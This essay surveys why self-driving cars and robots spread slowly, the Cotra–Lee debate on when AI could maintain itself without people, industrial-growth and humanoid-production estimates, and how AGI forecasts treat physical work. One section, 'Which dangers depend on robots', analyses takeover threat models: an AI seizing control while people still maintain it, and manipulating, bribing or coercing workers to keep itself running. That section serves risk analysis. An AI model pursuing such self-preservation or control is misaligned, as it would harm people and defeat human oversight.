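Tesla is far behind Waymo. According to Brooks, it began a service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. That October, Elon Musk promised 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year, but a month later he spoke of doubling the fleet, to about 60. In July 2026, Brooks wrote that Tesla's taxis still had a person inside or in a car following them. Chinese companies have operated on a scale closer to Waymo's. Baidu's Apollo Go reported more than 250,000 driverless rides in its busiest week of October 2025, about as many as Waymo had given in a week that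 April.

Robotaxis are a real business but a tiny part of road transport. The US has about 260 million cars, and Waymo operates roughly one in every 58,000 of them.

### From 99% to 99.99%

Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who founded Understanding AI, discusses the delay in self-driving cars with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. He says Waymo's software was already handling 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

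Suppose a car meets one tricky situation per mile. If it handles 99% of them correctly, it makes a mistake every 100 miles, and at 99.99%, every 10,000 miles. Engineers who want 50 mistakes to study therefore need 5,000 miles of driving at 99%, but 500,000 miles at 99.99%. They then have to drive a similar distance to check that their changes worked. The later mistakes also have less in common, so each fix tends to prevent fewer of them.

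How long it takes to get from 99% to 99.99% depends on how quickly mistakes become rarer with experience. If the mistake rate is inversely proportional to the total distance driven, it takes 100 times as many miles, which a company that doubled its total every year would reach in 6.6 years. If the mistake rate falls only with the square root of the distance, it takes 10,000 times as many miles, and the same company would need 13.3 years. Google started its project in 2009 and, by Lee's account, took about seven years to reach 99%. Getting from there to 99.99% could easily take longer, and a forecaster who assumed the wrong one of these two relationships would be off by nearly seven years.

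Self-driving is only possible because most mistakes are harmless. If every mistake were serious, handling even 99.99% of tricky situations correctly would be far from enough. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have a crash that kills or seriously injures someone about once every 4.8 million miles. A car that faced one tricky situation per mile would have to get through 99.99998% of them without such a crash to match human drivers.

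Waymo's cars still can't handle some situations. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that some entered closed freeway lanes and others failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. According to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026), there were only 11 known entries into closed lanes, but Waymo had no final fix and was keeping its cars off freeways.

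Another of Brooks's examples, which sounds less dangerous, happened outside his house. A FedEx truck was unloading a nine-foot pallet on a steep, narrow street when an empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks had to walk toward the car three times to make it back up. He thinks a human driver would have seen what was happening and turned round. The Waymo eventually turned round too, probably after a remote worker told it where to go.

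### How many miles prove that a car is safe

A company also has to show that its cars are safe, which takes longest for the worst outcomes because they are so rare. Suppose that human drivers cause some kind of crash at a rate of λ per mile, and a self-driving car travels m miles without one. If the car were no safer than a person, the chance of such a clean record would be:

e^(−λm)

For 95% confidence that the car is safer, this chance must be at most 5%, so m must be at least about 3/λ. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this formula to the US death rate, then 1.09 per 100 million miles, and got 275 million miles. The table compares this distance with those needed for less serious crashes, using Waymo's figures for human drivers. The small fleet is 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph. The large fleet covers 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's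 did by early 2026.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one | Small fleet | Large fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 2 weeks | 1–2 days |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 8 months | 4 weeks |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 12.5 years | 16 months |

These are the shortest possible distances. A single fatal crash would raise the last one to about 435 million miles, even if another driver caused it. The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same, but developers change it constantly. Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, which are much more common, so it could produce convincing results sooner.

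Results from a single city are weaker evidence. Waymo (2026) estimates that a typical human driver would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the 5.4 million miles its cars had driven in Atlanta. An average driver would have a 30% chance of driving that far without one.

A new company needs to run many cars to prove that they are safe, but it may struggle to get permission to run that many before it has the proof. Waymo dealt with this by starting with human drivers at the wheel and expanding gradually, which took years.

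### Cities, helpers, permits and factories

Waymo prepares each city separately. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reports that the company planned to begin preparing for its first German service by mapping the streets and testing with specialists at the wheel. After these steps, Waymo usually offers driverless rides first to employees, then to people on a waiting list, and finally to everyone. In Dallas and Houston, the last step took about six months.

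This preparation used to take much longer, and mapping no longer seems to be the main constraint. In the Phoenix area, Waymo began trial rides for selected members of the public in 2017 but did not open a fully driverless service to everyone until 2020. On 8 July 2026, it announced that it would soon start driverless trips for employees in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and by mid-September it was carrying members of the public in all four. In October, it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five cities within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

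People outside the car still do some of the work. Brooks describes three groups: customer service agents, remote workers who tell a car what to do when its software can't work it out, and gig workers who earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Companies don't publish how often their cars need human help, though Brooks says it is believed to be every few miles. He thinks this rate will determine whether robotaxis make money, since their economic advantage comes from not paying a driver.

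Remote help can also fail when many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests piled up while stationary cars blocked junctions. If 1,000 cars each ask one question an hour and each answer takes a minute, 17 people can keep up. If a power cut makes each car ask every three minutes, the company needs about 333 people.

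Permits cause delays that engineers can do little about. Waymo had planned to start commercial service in London in September 2026 but still had no permit by the middle of that month (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*). An accident can set a company back much further. In 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and Cruise was not fully open about what had happened. General Motors suspended the robotaxi service that year and closed it in 2024.

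Finally, a robotaxi service needs cars, and depots where people clean and charge them, and better driving software does not by itself produce either. Waymo had 1,500 cars in May 2025 and was preparing to build 2,000 more at a plant in Arizona. It has since added a new van, the Ojai, and begun testing a Hyundai model. Its fleet has tripled in those 18 months, helped by a $16 billion investment round that closed in early 2026.

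### A box on wheels

Lee describes a much simpler robot that also spread slowly. Six years before his conversation with Cotra, he visited George Mason University to see delivery robots made by the company Starship, which were wheeled boxes that carried lunch along the pavement at four miles an hour. They worked well, and Lee wrote an article suggesting that they would soon be everywhere. Starship is now far bigger, but most places still don't have its robots.

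Lee doesn't know exactly why, but he suspects a combination of unreliable parts, repairs, human labour and low profit on each delivery. He doubts that Starship needed any major breakthrough in hardware. Brooks counts at least three people in every robot food delivery: one to load the robot, a customer to unload it and a remote operator in case of trouble.

A slow, light robot is much less dangerous than a car, so the difficulty of proving safety can't explain most of the delay in deploying such robots. A robot can also do its job and still cost too much to maintain. Understanding AI reports that the purchase price has historically been well under half of the total cost of putting a robot to work.

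### Is manipulation where driving was in 2015?

In an essay that Understanding AI quotes, the roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins write that robot learning for manipulation "feels like it felt in 2015 in self-driving cars". They call recent progress a real breakthrough. But self-driving in 2015 also had impressive demonstrations, many new companies and a widespread belief that only a few years of work remained. If manipulation followed the same timetable, robots would reach roughly Waymo's present scale in 2037.

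Manipulation could take longer than self-driving for several reasons. A kitchen robot has to touch things all the time, which a car's software mostly tries to avoid. Brooks points out that a driver has only three controls (steering, engine and brakes), whereas a humanoid has around 80 joints. Cars can also collect good training data by recording what their drivers do with the wheel and pedals, but there is no equivalent record of the forces in people's hands. Finally, a household robot would have to do hundreds of different jobs instead of just one.

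Other differences favour robots. A dropped cup does far less harm than a crash, so a company can let its robots fail while they learn. It can also measure their reliability quickly, since 100 robots could move thousands of cups in a day. A robot can usually retry a failed task, such as opening a jar, which a car can't do after misjudging a gap at 40 mph.

Companies can also keep robots away from people and limit what the robots handle. Understanding AI visited a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse where a Galbot robot took boxes off shelves and put them in a chute, taking about 40 seconds per box. The company had to train the robot on each new product, much as Waymo has to prepare for each new city, but said this took only five minutes.

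These advantages shrink in a home, where a robot may be carrying a hot pan near a toddler. To show with 95% confidence that its robots seriously injure someone less than once in a million working hours, a company would need 3 million hours without a serious injury. That would take 1,000 robots working eight hours a day just over a year. This is easier than proving a low death rate for cars, but it still requires a large fleet in real homes. The comparison with 2015 is therefore much more convincing for unsupervised household robots than for a robot arm behind a fence, which can be worth buying once it does one job cheaply.

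### Pretrained models and the pace of expansion

The biggest difference from 2015 may be that robot developers can now start with large pretrained models that contain a lot of information about objects, language and physical scenes. If so, Tellex and Watkins's comparison is too pessimistic. If this information also helps with driving, companies that use such models should be able to enter new cities faster and with less local data.

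Waymo's expansion has accelerated, from three metropolitan areas at the start of 2025 to five at the end of that year and about 14 by September 2026. In 2024, its researchers described EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Google's general-purpose model Gemini. EMMA could plan a car's path directly from camera images, but it took in only a few images at a time, did not use laser sensors and needed a lot of computing power. General-purpose models could explain the faster expansion, but so could the large amounts of money, cars and driving experience Waymo gained over the following two years. There seems to be no public comparison that separates their effects.

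Tesla's record is weak evidence against the idea that progress in general-purpose AI carries over to driving. Tesla relies heavily on neural networks trained on video from its customers' cars, without the detailed maps and laser sensors that Waymo uses. This approach should make it easy to enter new cities, yet Tesla has expanded much less than Waymo. The evidence is weak because Tesla's networks are not general-purpose models like Gemini. If a newcomer started with a general-purpose model and matched Waymo's safety record after driving a small fraction of Waymo's miles, that would be much stronger evidence in favour of carry-over.

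### Capability dates and deployment dates

Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that people make bad predictions when they confuse the time a technology takes to develop with the time it takes to spread. Urmson, for example, implied that driverless cars would be ready around the end of 2019, and about a year later Waymo was carrying the public without drivers in part of the Phoenix area. His forecast was nearly right about what the technology could do in a favourable place, but for nearly all of the US it is still wrong about when teenagers could do without a driving licence.

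The record of self-driving cars therefore supports later and less precise forecasts of when robots will work reliably without supervision, because nobody could tell in 2015 how long it would take to remove the last few mistakes in a thousand. It is a poor reason to delay forecasts of when a robot will first perform a task. Brooks was too pessimistic about self-driving cars in San Francisco, and robots completed most of Benjie Holson's household challenges sooner than Holson expected.

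Forecasts of widespread use should change the most. Waymo's fleet has been doubling about every 11 months. If it kept up that pace, which would be fast for any manufacturer, it would reach a million cars in 2034, still less than 1% of the cars in the US. More capable AI might speed up some of this by improving the software or designing better factories. But much of the delay came from test miles, permits and manufacturing, which AI research largely doesn't need, so the delay gives little reason to expect superintelligence itself to be late.

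## What AI could do in the physical world while robots lag

A superintelligence that arrived before capable robots could still write software, design engines, trade shares, hack computers and persuade people as soon as it had chips to run on. It could also operate drones, cranes and other machines that already have motors and sensors. Work that takes skilled hands in unpredictable places would speed up much less. For example, electricians would still have to wire a better power station even if the AI designed it in a day.

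The AI would depend on that kind of work to keep its chips and electricity supply running. In 2026, Cotra and Lee debated in the magazine Asterisk how long AI will go on needing people.

### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI would reach the milestone of self-sufficiency if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would have to maintain power lines and buildings to stay switched on. To grow, it would also have to mine quartz, refine it into silicon, etch the silicon into chips and build new power plants.

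The definition of self-sufficient AI covers what companies have deployed as well as what AI can do. If robots could maintain power stations but people still did the job, AI would not be self-sufficient. Cotra expected this gap between capability and deployment to last no more than a couple of years, because AI companies and their suppliers would race to automate their own production. She thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

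A later post on Planned Obsolescence gives reasons to expect AI research to be automated before chip and power production. The resulting AI could probably learn new skills, including robot control, from far less data than today's systems need. The remaining work would then mostly be building enough robots and putting them in enough places.

Timothy B. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% to 20%.

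### Where Cotra and Lee disagree

Before the debate, Lee wrote that AI might well have the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years but would lack enough robot bodies to use them. Cotra, by contrast, thinks today's humanoids are not very useful mainly because the AI controlling them is poor. If she is right, better AI could put existing robots to work almost immediately.

Lee doubts that existing robots are good enough, especially their hands. But he also says that cheap, reliable robots with crude hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to have, say, bigger knobs. People who farm and weld with a two-fingered hook are evidence for this. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, relays a report that the humanoid's hands break and that its AI can't cope with new situations. This would support both Lee's doubts about hands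 and the view that intelligence is a bottleneck.

Lee's point about repairs is harder to answer. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. A robot that worked at that pace and was idle 40% of the time, like the Unitree G1, would still pay for itself in about 20 weeks. But Lee imagines a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week. If the slower robot failed that often, it would do about $1,500 worth of work between failures, and however good its software was, a repair that cost more than that would cancel out its earnings.

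Self-sufficient AI would need its robots to do at least as much work as their upkeep required, even though it would not need to make a profit. If a robot broke down after a week's work, and other robots had to do more than a week's work to make the parts and fix it, the robots could not even maintain themselves.

The two also disagree about who or what will do the last few percent of each job. Lee expects companies to buy specialised machines that do 95% to 99% of a job and to hire people for the rest, because a humanoid that did everything would cost more and break more often. For example, a person might carry boxes of parts to a robot bolted to the floor. The remaining tasks are scattered across the world, in places such as a Chilean mine, the top of a telephone pole or the crawl space under a house, so one small group of workers couldn't do them all. Cotra expects general-purpose robots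 to take over these tasks. Language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time, through very broad training, and she thinks physical skills will follow the same pattern.

Knowledge that nobody has written down is another obstacle. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing, leaving only the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest from textbooks and experiments.

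Lee's thought experiment makes the problem look harder than it probably is, since real automation would take years and the experts would still be there to answer questions. Cotra's first reply works well for chip factories, which can't keep up with demand from AI companies, but less well for the thousands of suppliers further up the supply chain. A firm that makes an obscure valve, for example, has little reason to spend money recording what its staff know.

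Finally, AI might not need ordinary robots. Cotra thinks a superintelligence in a data centre could direct laboratory work that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Bacteria show that such machines are physically possible, but not how soon anyone could design a useful one. Lee replies that aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. He suspects that matching a body that heals itself would also take a new kind of technology and decades of work. Intelligence matters most to this part of the dispute, because Cotra thinks systems far smarter than people would discover radically new technology much faster than Lee expects.

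### How much of the work needs hands

Lee and Cotra argue from examples, but labour statistics give a rough idea of how much physical work AI would have to take over. Binder used the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He replaced the workers with robots and chips and worked out which industries an economy would need if it existed only to build more of itself. Consumer goods and most services almost vanish from this economy, while construction, machinery and electrical equipment dominate it.

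He then looked up the occupations in these industries and split them into activities using O*NET, a US government database of what each job involves. He weighted each activity by the number of people who perform it and sorted the activities by what it would take to automate them.

| Kind of work | Share of labour | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible remotely | More than half | Paperwork, coordination |
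| Operating machines | 6% | Driving a truck or crane |
| Perception | 8% | Reading an instrument, inspecting a part |
| Manual work in factories | About 17% | Assembly, packing |
| Manual work in the field | About 11% | Laying pipes, bolting steel frames |
| Manual installation and repair | About 6% | Connecting and fixing equipment |

Manual work makes up 33% of the total. Half of manual work is in factories, where engineers can arrange everything to suit a machine. Another 32% of it is outdoors, where the ground and weather vary. The remaining 18% is installation and repair, which is probably the hardest to automate because each breakdown is different and the faulty part is often in a cramped space.

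These figures are for an economy without nurses, cooks or babysitters, so they measure how much manual work AI would need in order to expand, not how many of today's jobs it could do. They also don't measure how much a factory depends on each activity. A technician might spend nearly the whole shift at a screen and ten minutes freeing a jammed part, but without those ten minutes the production line stops. Weighting activities by the number of workers hides the importance of such tasks, which are another example of Lee's last 1%.

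The estimate for construction is the least reliable. Binder judged the tasks by their general character instead of assessing each one. He concluded that machines could do them because the pieces are large, the work is coarse and machines already supply most of the force. He also assumed that AGI would control robots about as well as a person could. If robots stayed clumsy, people would have to keep doing most of the 33%. Driving took years to automate, so the 6% may also be slow to automate.

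He guesses that with AGI in charge, today's technology would fail at only a few percent of the work. Most of that would be threading cables, the most delicate handling, and work done by feel and out of sight, such as fastening a connector behind a flange. A larger share would be possible but awkward in buildings designed for people. He expects both shares to shrink as companies redesign their equipment. For example, a factory can deliver a power room fully wired, and a robot can swap out a failed module so that it can be repaired on a bench, as airlines already do with aircraft parts.

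The leftovers would limit growth less than one might expect, because people freed from other tasks could do them. If people still had to do a fraction h of the work behind each product, the same workforce could support this much production:

maximum output = today's output × 1/h

In Binder's example, people are needed for only one task in 20, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. If people had to do all the manual work, which is 33% of the total, production could still triple. This assumes that former office workers would be willing and able to lay pipes, and would live where the pipes were needed.

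### People as an AI's hands

AI could make such workers useful sooner by supplying the knowledge that an engineer or technician spends years acquiring. Each worker would wear a camera and an earpiece, and the AI would watch the job and tell them what to do.

Cotra asked whether a thousand unskilled people working this way could keep an AI population going. Lee thought a thousand was far too few, but he accepted the general idea. He said an AI could in theory run a whole society like this, making all the high-level decisions, a decade or longer before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. This fits his view that the human body will be much harder to replace than human expertise. He hopes people would refuse to live that way.

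Lee and Cotra differ widely on how many people it would take. Lee suggests tens of millions, because somebody has to be at each mine and each telephone pole. Cotra imagines millions of robots doing most of the physical work, with perhaps only thousands of people doing the rest.

Instructions can replace knowledge more easily than manual skill. An AI speaking through an earpiece can tell a beginner which valve to close, but it can't give them a welder's steady hand. The AI also has to understand what the camera shows, and even frontier models still often misjudge whether an object will fit or is within reach. The method should therefore work best at first for inspections, simple assembly and replacing parts.

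### The industrial explosion

Directing people is also the first of three stages in *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought. They think this stage could multiply physical output about tenfold within a few years. In the second stage, robots replace the people, and robot factories build more robot factories, doubling in number about once a year at first. The third stage is nanotechnology, which could grow much faster.

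Binder used the input-output tables to estimate a similar rate for the second stage. A fully automated economy using the production methods of 2017 could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years including construction time. The US economy takes decades to double because it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces. Building many more factories would be pointless today because there would be nobody to work in them. If factories could also make their own workers, reinvesting nearly everything would be worthwhile.

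The start would be slower, because few robots or machine tools exist to build more. In Binder's model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and then again in two. Total production would take several years to double.

This calculation shows what the materials and machines would allow if robots could do the work, but not whether robots will be able to do it. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, similarly objected that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Governments might also forbid such an explosion. Binder replies that the profits would be enormous and that some country would always be tempted to go ahead. He calls a few years' delay in adopting AGI a rounding error compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, but those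 years would matter a great deal to anyone trying to prepare for it.

### How many robots there are

Such an explosion would start with few humanoid robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025, along with 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robot arms. They also made 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, most of which were vacuum cleaners.

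Humanoid production is growing quickly, but counts differ. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts shipments in the first half of the year at just over 22,000. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) gives a total of more than 38,000 for nine months. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a Chinese industry committee's figure of over 40,000 in six months from China alone. The organisations may be counting different machines as humanoids.

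Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The rise has begun, but most of these robots are not replacing workers. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research or data collection. Manufacturing and warehouses together took 18%, or about 4,000 robots. Tesla has started making its Optimus humanoid in California and may begin delivering it to customers in 2027 (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*).

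If humanoids suddenly became able to do most manual work, factories would need time to catch up. Denain and Rivière think a new plant would take 6 to 9 months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers, which are one type, and the world makes about 3 million of them a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else buys any.

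They estimate that if demand took off at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If manufacturers made 5 to 10 million in 2031 and doubled production every year, the total number made would pass 100 million in 2034 or 2035 and a billion three years later. Those are the two figures Lee mentions for replacing people.

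The lower figure falls just inside Cotra's ten years, but only if capable robots arrive almost immediately and don't wear out. Denain and Rivière also assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion. A superintelligence might do it faster, especially once robots could help build the factories.

### Which dangers depend on robots

An AI trying to harm people would not need to wait for better robots. Hacking, fraud and persuasion require only computers, and Binder notes that the US government temporarily placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 because of its hacking abilities. Other harms would require physical work, but people or existing machines could do much of it.

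| Danger | What the AI would need |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, fraud, mass persuasion | Computers |
| Making a dangerous pathogen | A few willing or deceived people, or an automated laboratory |
| Attacks with armed drones | Existing types of robot, and people to build and maintain them |
| Taking power while people still maintain the AI | The cooperation of many workers, willing or not |
| Causing human extinction and surviving it | Self-sufficiency |

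*Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* explains that AI can currently do physical harm mostly by acting through people. The most dangerous actions need several people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or warn others. Capable robots would remove this protection, but it is already imperfect, because some people have come to believe that a chatbot is sentient and tried to carry out what they took to be its wishes. The ability to assassinate world leaders or run a biological laboratory without human help might be enough for an AI system to cause a catastrophe, even without a robot army.

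An AI's ability to maintain itself without people matters most for the risk of extinction. As Planned Obsolescence points out, an AI that killed everyone before it could maintain itself would soon shut down. That prospect should deter an AI that wants to survive and understands what it depends on, but it would not stop a reckless AI or a person who used AI to make a pathogen.

Dependence on people also doesn't rule out a takeover. Cotra thinks that AI could plausibly seize and keep control of the world while people still did essential physical jobs, and that it could later become self-sufficient by manipulating or coercing them. Those workers could in principle shut the AI down by refusing to work, but they would have to know what was happening and act together. A technician replacing a transformer may not know that the repair helps the AI.

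Governments could become dangerous in a related way. Binder argues that rulers have had to pay attention to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Automated factories and weapons would end that need, much as oil revenue already lets some governments ignore their people. A country that automated first would also gain a large military advantage, since an economy that doubles every year quadruples in two. This danger does depend on robots, at least in factories. But drones don't need hands to fight, and the war in Ukraine has shown how quickly small workshops can start making them. According to Denain and Rivière, production of one type of small attack drone grew from such workshops to more than 2 million a year.

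Cotra wants someone to measure how much protection human labour still provides by mapping the steps in producing chips and electricity and counting the people each step needs. She guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI might need to bribe, threaten or persuade only a small group to keep itself running.

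## How the robot question changes forecast dates

Self-sufficient AI, by definition, has to do physical work. Cotra thinks such AI will more likely than not exist within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years. Most published forecasts of AGI and superintelligence use narrower definitions. Some of these require a robot to build a model car, and others don't require the AI to move anything.

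### The model car

Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from volunteers, has had two questions about general AI since 2020. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) requires no physical work. The AI has to hold a convincing conversation, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the maths section of the SAT, and learn to explore the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

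*When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) is stricter. The AI must pass a "2-hour, adversarial Turing test", in which judges try to expose it as a machine. It must also answer expert questions, write programs, and control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions written for people. One successful demonstration is enough, so an AI that usually fails at the assembly could still pass.

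A single system has to do all of this. According to notes by the designer Andy Matuschak, the terms say it should be able to "identify objects during model assembly" and should not be "cobbled together" from specialised parts. This could lead to a dispute over whether two models working together count as one system. GPT-6 Astra has already supervised the robot model π0.5 in memory tests, and a similar pair might build the car before any single model could.

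In late October 2025, the Metaculus forecast was October 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for general AI, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045. By 15 March 2026, the date for general AI had moved to September 2032, according to a copy of the page on Longterm Wiki. These forecasts predate GPT-6 Astra. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money market with the same terms, has shown an expected date of 2036. That figure is an average, which a few very late forecasts can pull well past the median.

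The gap of five years and eight months in October 2025 is the closest thing to a measurement of how much later a robot test makes the forecast date. It probably overstates the delay, because the general AI question also has a much harder conversation test. That question's requirements for answering expert questions and programming should add little, because language models already do well at both.

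Forecasters' median estimate on Metaculus was that superintelligence would follow weakly general AI by 32.8 months. Counting from October 2027, superintelligence would arrive in the middle of 2030, about three years before the forecast date for the robot to build its car. The forecasts contradict each other if this superintelligence has to do physical work. Otherwise, forecasters expect superintelligence to come before a fairly modest feat of manipulation. Only 332 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,800 for general AI, and medians from different groups don't have to be consistent.

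### Every task or every cognitive task

AI Impacts, a research group, set a much higher bar in a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers. It asked when unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task, which includes plumbing and surgery. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, but the date for machines being able to take over every occupation was 2116. The two dates should be close together, because machines that could do every task could also do every job. The AI Futures Project adds in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that the answers depended heavily on whether the survey asked for years or for probabilities, and it suspects that most experts haven't thought deeply about when AGI will arrive.

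In 2016, AI Impacts also asked researchers about individual tasks. They expected machines to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee by about 2022. Robots can now fold simple clothes fairly reliably, but they are still too slow to meet that standard. The researchers did not expect AI to write a good high-school essay until 2026, but language models were doing that by 2023.

A newer survey leaves physical work out of its definition of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a round held in April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercial system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical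 tasks in every "primarily non-physical occupation", at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts' median date was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI is roughly 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), so the experts' overall median is between 2050 and 2065.

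Part of this forecast may have been out of date almost immediately. The experts also expected the length of software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured in human working time, to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured just over 3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey had closed.

The experts gave a later date for AGI without physical work than AI Impacts's researchers had given for machines that could do everything. Excluding physical work can't explain that later date, or why the respondents in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than people "at every cognitive task". Who answers a survey, and when, seems to affect the date at least as much as whether physical work counts.

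### White-collar milestones

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a series of milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher could replace all the human researchers at an AI company. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would be at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The gap between a superintelligence and the best humans would be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

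The test for TED-AI and superintelligence is whether the AI could take over 95% of remote jobs in the US, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. Physical work doesn't count. Teleoperating a robot is technically a remote job, but it could fall within the 5% that the AI is allowed to miss.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts only slightly earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought this milestone would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

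They changed their minds mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. A model that was so far off after three months could easily be wrong again, in either direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the forecast dates should be earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

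Robots could affect these dates even though the definitions leave them out. In the median case of the group's December 2025 model, better research judgement alone was not enough to make AI progress accelerate. Each doubling of the speed-up from AI took 20% longer than the last, so reaching superintelligence quickly depended partly on getting more chips. The model gave a 43% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within three years, which Eli Lifland raised to 60% in his own forecast. One of his main reasons was that the model omits automated chip production and automation of the wider economy. Capable robots would help with both, so they might bring superintelligence forward even if they aren't necessary for it.

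| Forecast | Does physical work count? | Date | Made in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | No | October 2027 | October 2025 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Yes, one assembly test | September 2032 | March 2026 |
| AI Impacts, every task | Yes | 2047 | 2023 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | Yes | 2116 | 2023 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | No | 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
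| Lifland and colleagues, Superhuman AI Researcher | No | Probably 2027 | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues, TED-AI | No | 35–65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 |

Forecasts of economic growth include physical work indirectly, because fast growth requires building things. In his 2025 podcast with Erdil, Barnett expected that in 10 to 15 years AI would have the abilities needed for the economy to grow by 30% a year, but his median for the growth itself was about 20 years. He was only 70–80% sure that such AI would produce this growth. At 75%, the growth becomes 50% likely only once the AI is 67% likely to exist (0.5 ÷ 0.75). Erdil thought that even AI able to do any remote job was about 30 years away, so his late dates did not depend on robots alone.

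### A worked example

An illustrative example shows how much the treatment of robots can change a date when everything else stays the same. None of the numbers is a forecast. Let:

G = 2028, the year in which AI reasoning reaches the bar for superintelligence

R = 2040, the year in which robots reach it if robotics continues on its own trend

h = 4, the number of years superhuman AI would need to finish robotics

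| Assumption | Formula | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Only cognitive work counts | G | 2028 |
| Physical work counts, and general intelligence carries over | max(G, min(R, G + h)) | 2032 |
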